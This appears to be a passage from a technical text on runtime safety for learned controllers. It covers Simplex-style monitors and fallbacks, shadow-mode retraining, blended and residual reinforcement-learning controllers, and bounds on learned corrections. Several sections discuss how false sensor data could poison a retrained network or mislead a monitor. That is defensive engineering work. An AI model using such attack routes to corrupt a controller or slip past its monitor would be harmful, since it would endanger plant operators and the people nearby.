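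Who returns control to the learned controller should depend on why the fallback took over. If the learned controller gave a dangerous command while every sensor was accurate, the monitor can return control automatically once the plant is well inside its safe set. If the sensor data were suspect, an automatic rule would rely on the same data, so engineers should make the decision. They should first find and close the route by which the false data entered, and compare the suspect sensor with an instrument the attacker could not have reached. Until then, the learned controller can run in the background while the monitor checks the commands it would have given.

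### Return and retraining in the Neural Simplex Architecture

Phan and colleagues designed the Neural Simplex Architecture to return control to the network automatically and to correct the network while the fallback is in control. They propose two rules for returning control. Under the first, the system simulates the plant under the learned controller for a number of steps and returns control only if the monitor would not have to intervene again in that time. Under the second, the system waits until the plant is far enough from the boundary at which the fallback takes over.

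A simulated rover that drives toward a target among obstacles used the second rule. When the rover is at its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the monitor hands control to the fallback if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle, which allows for braking and a safety distance. The monitor returns control to the learned controller only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The rover can cover the extra 0.4 metres in five control periods, so the fallback cannot be needed again immediately.

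While the fallback drives, the network runs in "shadow mode". At each step it proposes a command, and a simulation computes where that command would have taken the rover. If the command would have led to a state from which the fallback could not guarantee safety, the network receives a penalty of 20,000. Otherwise it receives its usual reward. The training algorithm, DDPG, then updates the network's weights.

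Of 10,000 simulated drives, 456 triggered a switch, and those drives provided about 71,000 updates. The researchers then tested the network on its own from 1,000 starting points.

| Network | Drives with a dangerous command | Drives that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100 | 865 |
| After 20,000 updates | 79 | 872 |
| After 50,000 updates | 43 | 907 |
| After 71,000 updates | 8 | 970 |

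Another 3 million samples of ordinary training helped less, because they were not concentrated on the situations where the network had failed. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, but the researchers report that the network also coped well, though not perfectly, with random obstacle fields it had not seen in training. It still needed the monitor, because eight drives in 1,000 were dangerous.

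A network trained with a fallback may never learn to avoid dangerous commands unless it is penalized for proposing them. In a separate experiment, the researchers used two methods to train networks to balance an inverted pendulum. In the first, the fallback's command silently replaced each dangerous proposal, and the network learned from the replacement. In the second, the network learned from its own dangerous proposal, with a penalty. When they tested the networks without a fallback, every run with the first method ended in a dangerous command, and none with the second did.

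### Retraining on false data

Phan and colleagues assume that the network and the fallback both know the plant's full, true state. During a sensor attack, retraining creates a new danger because the network can learn from false readings. The effect of false data injection normally ends when the false readings stop, but after retraining it can remain in the network's weights, as with data poisoning.

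How much damage this does depends on where the training data come from. Suppose the tank's thermometer is frozen at 10 degrees. A network trained on the measured temperatures will learn that turning the heater off does not cool the water. In shadow mode, a model calculates the result of each proposed command instead. Starting from 10 degrees, it correctly predicts 9.05 degrees after one second without heat. The sample is accurate, but it describes a state that the tank was not in. The attacker can therefore mainly influence which situations the network trains on. As new samples replace old ones in its memory, the network trains less on other situations.

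That protection disappears if the false data also reach the model, for example because engineers keep fitting it to recent measurements. The safest policy is to stop retraining whenever the monitor trips on suspect data, and to keep a copy of the weights from before the attack. Engineers can store the suspect data and use them later if they prove genuine. They should also test any retrained network on a fixed set of situations before it controls the plant again.

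### Making sure each return brings progress

Safe switching does not guarantee that the plant finishes its task. A robot could alternate forever between a learned controller that takes it away from its goal and a fallback that brings it back. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila, 2026) prevents this with a rule for returning control based on both progress and time.

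A function V measures how far the robot is from completing its task. A bad learned command can raise V by at most Δ, a rise called a debt, before the fallback takes over. The fallback must then lower V by at least δ, which is larger than Δ, and stay in charge for a minimum time before it may hand back control. Each full cycle therefore lowers V by at least δ − Δ, so the number of switches is finite. For example, if Δ were 0.5 and δ were 1, a robot that started with V = 4 could go through at most eight cycles.

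In 20 pairs of simulations, the robot reached its goal every time with this rule and 18 times without it, a difference too small to prove much. The researchers also ran 24 trials with a real 6,000-kilogram robot on asphalt and soft ground. The fallback took over in eight and returned control each time. Their proof requires exact knowledge of the state, and they do not claim that the real robot met the proof's conditions. With a false position reading, the debt could appear repaid while the robot was still moving away from its goal.

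### Blending the two commands

A designer can avoid switches by letting both controllers act at once. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), one of several recent works to compare such options, favours Simplex for computers with limited power, because blended controllers are hard to certify and filters that adjust each command can make the command chatter.

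Ramakrishna and colleagues tested blending the steering commands of two controllers on a model car of about one-tenth scale. One controller was a neural network that steered from camera images, and the other used conventional image processing to find the lane markings. A reinforcement-learning program chose how much weight each command got and also set the speed. It gave the network's command 95 percent of the weight on straights and about 80 percent in curves. The car left the track 60 percent less often than with the network alone.

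The researchers recommend the method only where a plant can tolerate some violations of its limits, which an attack could cause. If the tank's network outputs no heat while the P controller outputs the full 20 units, and the network has 80 percent of the weight, the heater receives 4 units and the water cools toward 4 degrees. At 95 percent, it cools toward 1 degree. The car's conventional controller used the same camera as the network, so a forged image could have misled both.

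### A limited learned correction

In another arrangement, called residual reinforcement learning, a classical controller always drives the plant and the network only adds a correction. *Residual reinforcement learning for disturbance-resilient control under modeling uncertainties* (Adetifa, Donatus and Udekwe, 2026) tried this on a simulated aircraft. The controllers moved the elevator, a surface on the tail, to make the nose rise or fall at a chosen rate.

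| Controller | Settling time | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| PID alone | 1.42 s | 19.0% |
| Network alone (DDPG) | 17.75 s | 0.7% |
| PID plus learned correction | 0.98 s | 0.3% |

The combination was clearly the best of the three, although the PID controller overshot by 19 percent and could have been tuned better. Adetifa and colleagues did not test with false sensor readings or prove that the combined loop is stable.

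For security, the size of the correction matters most. On the tank, a correction enters the equation at the same point as a draught. If trusted software limits it to d heater units in either direction, the P controller settles at most

K d / (1 + K Kp)

degrees from where it would have settled without the correction. With K = 1 and Kp = 4, that is 0.2d. The limit also holds for a correction that changes over time, because the tank's response to a short pulse of heat never changes sign. A correction of up to 5 units can therefore move the water by at most 1 degree, even if an attacker controls the network completely. On the unstable reactor, with the same gain, the largest lasting shift is d/3.

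The same limit determines how much the network can help. With d = 2, the network can cancel the usual draught exactly, which removes the P controller's 0.4-degree error, but under attack it can double that error to 0.8 degrees. A designer can weigh this benefit against the risk before installation, and the limit does not depend on a monitor detecting the attack in time.

A bias of b in the P controller's own reading adds a further 0.8b, which the bound does not cover. If that thermometer reads 2 degrees too high in a 2-unit draught, the bias and the draught together lower the water by 2 degrees, so the correction has to stay within 10 units to keep the water above 6 degrees. The bound is also useless if d is too large. Adetifa and colleagues describe their correction as bounded, but the only limits they give are those of the elevator, 25 degrees either way and 60 degrees per second. A network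 that can make corrections that large could override the PID controller.

### Letting the network adjust only the gains

A network that can only change the gains, within fixed bounds, cannot directly command full power or none. On the tank, if the reading is true and the gain is kept between 1 and 4, a 2-unit draught cannot push settled water more than 1 degree from its setpoint, however the network varies the gain. If the reading is false, the network cannot remove the bias, as explained in the earlier comparison of learned tuning.

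On other plants, the designer has to limit how quickly or how often the gains may change, as well as bounding their values. The vehicle became unstable when k alternated between 1 and 4, although each value was safe on its own. A network that adjusted k could produce the same growing swings without any switch between controllers. On the vehicle, the 7-second dwell time would be a safe limit.
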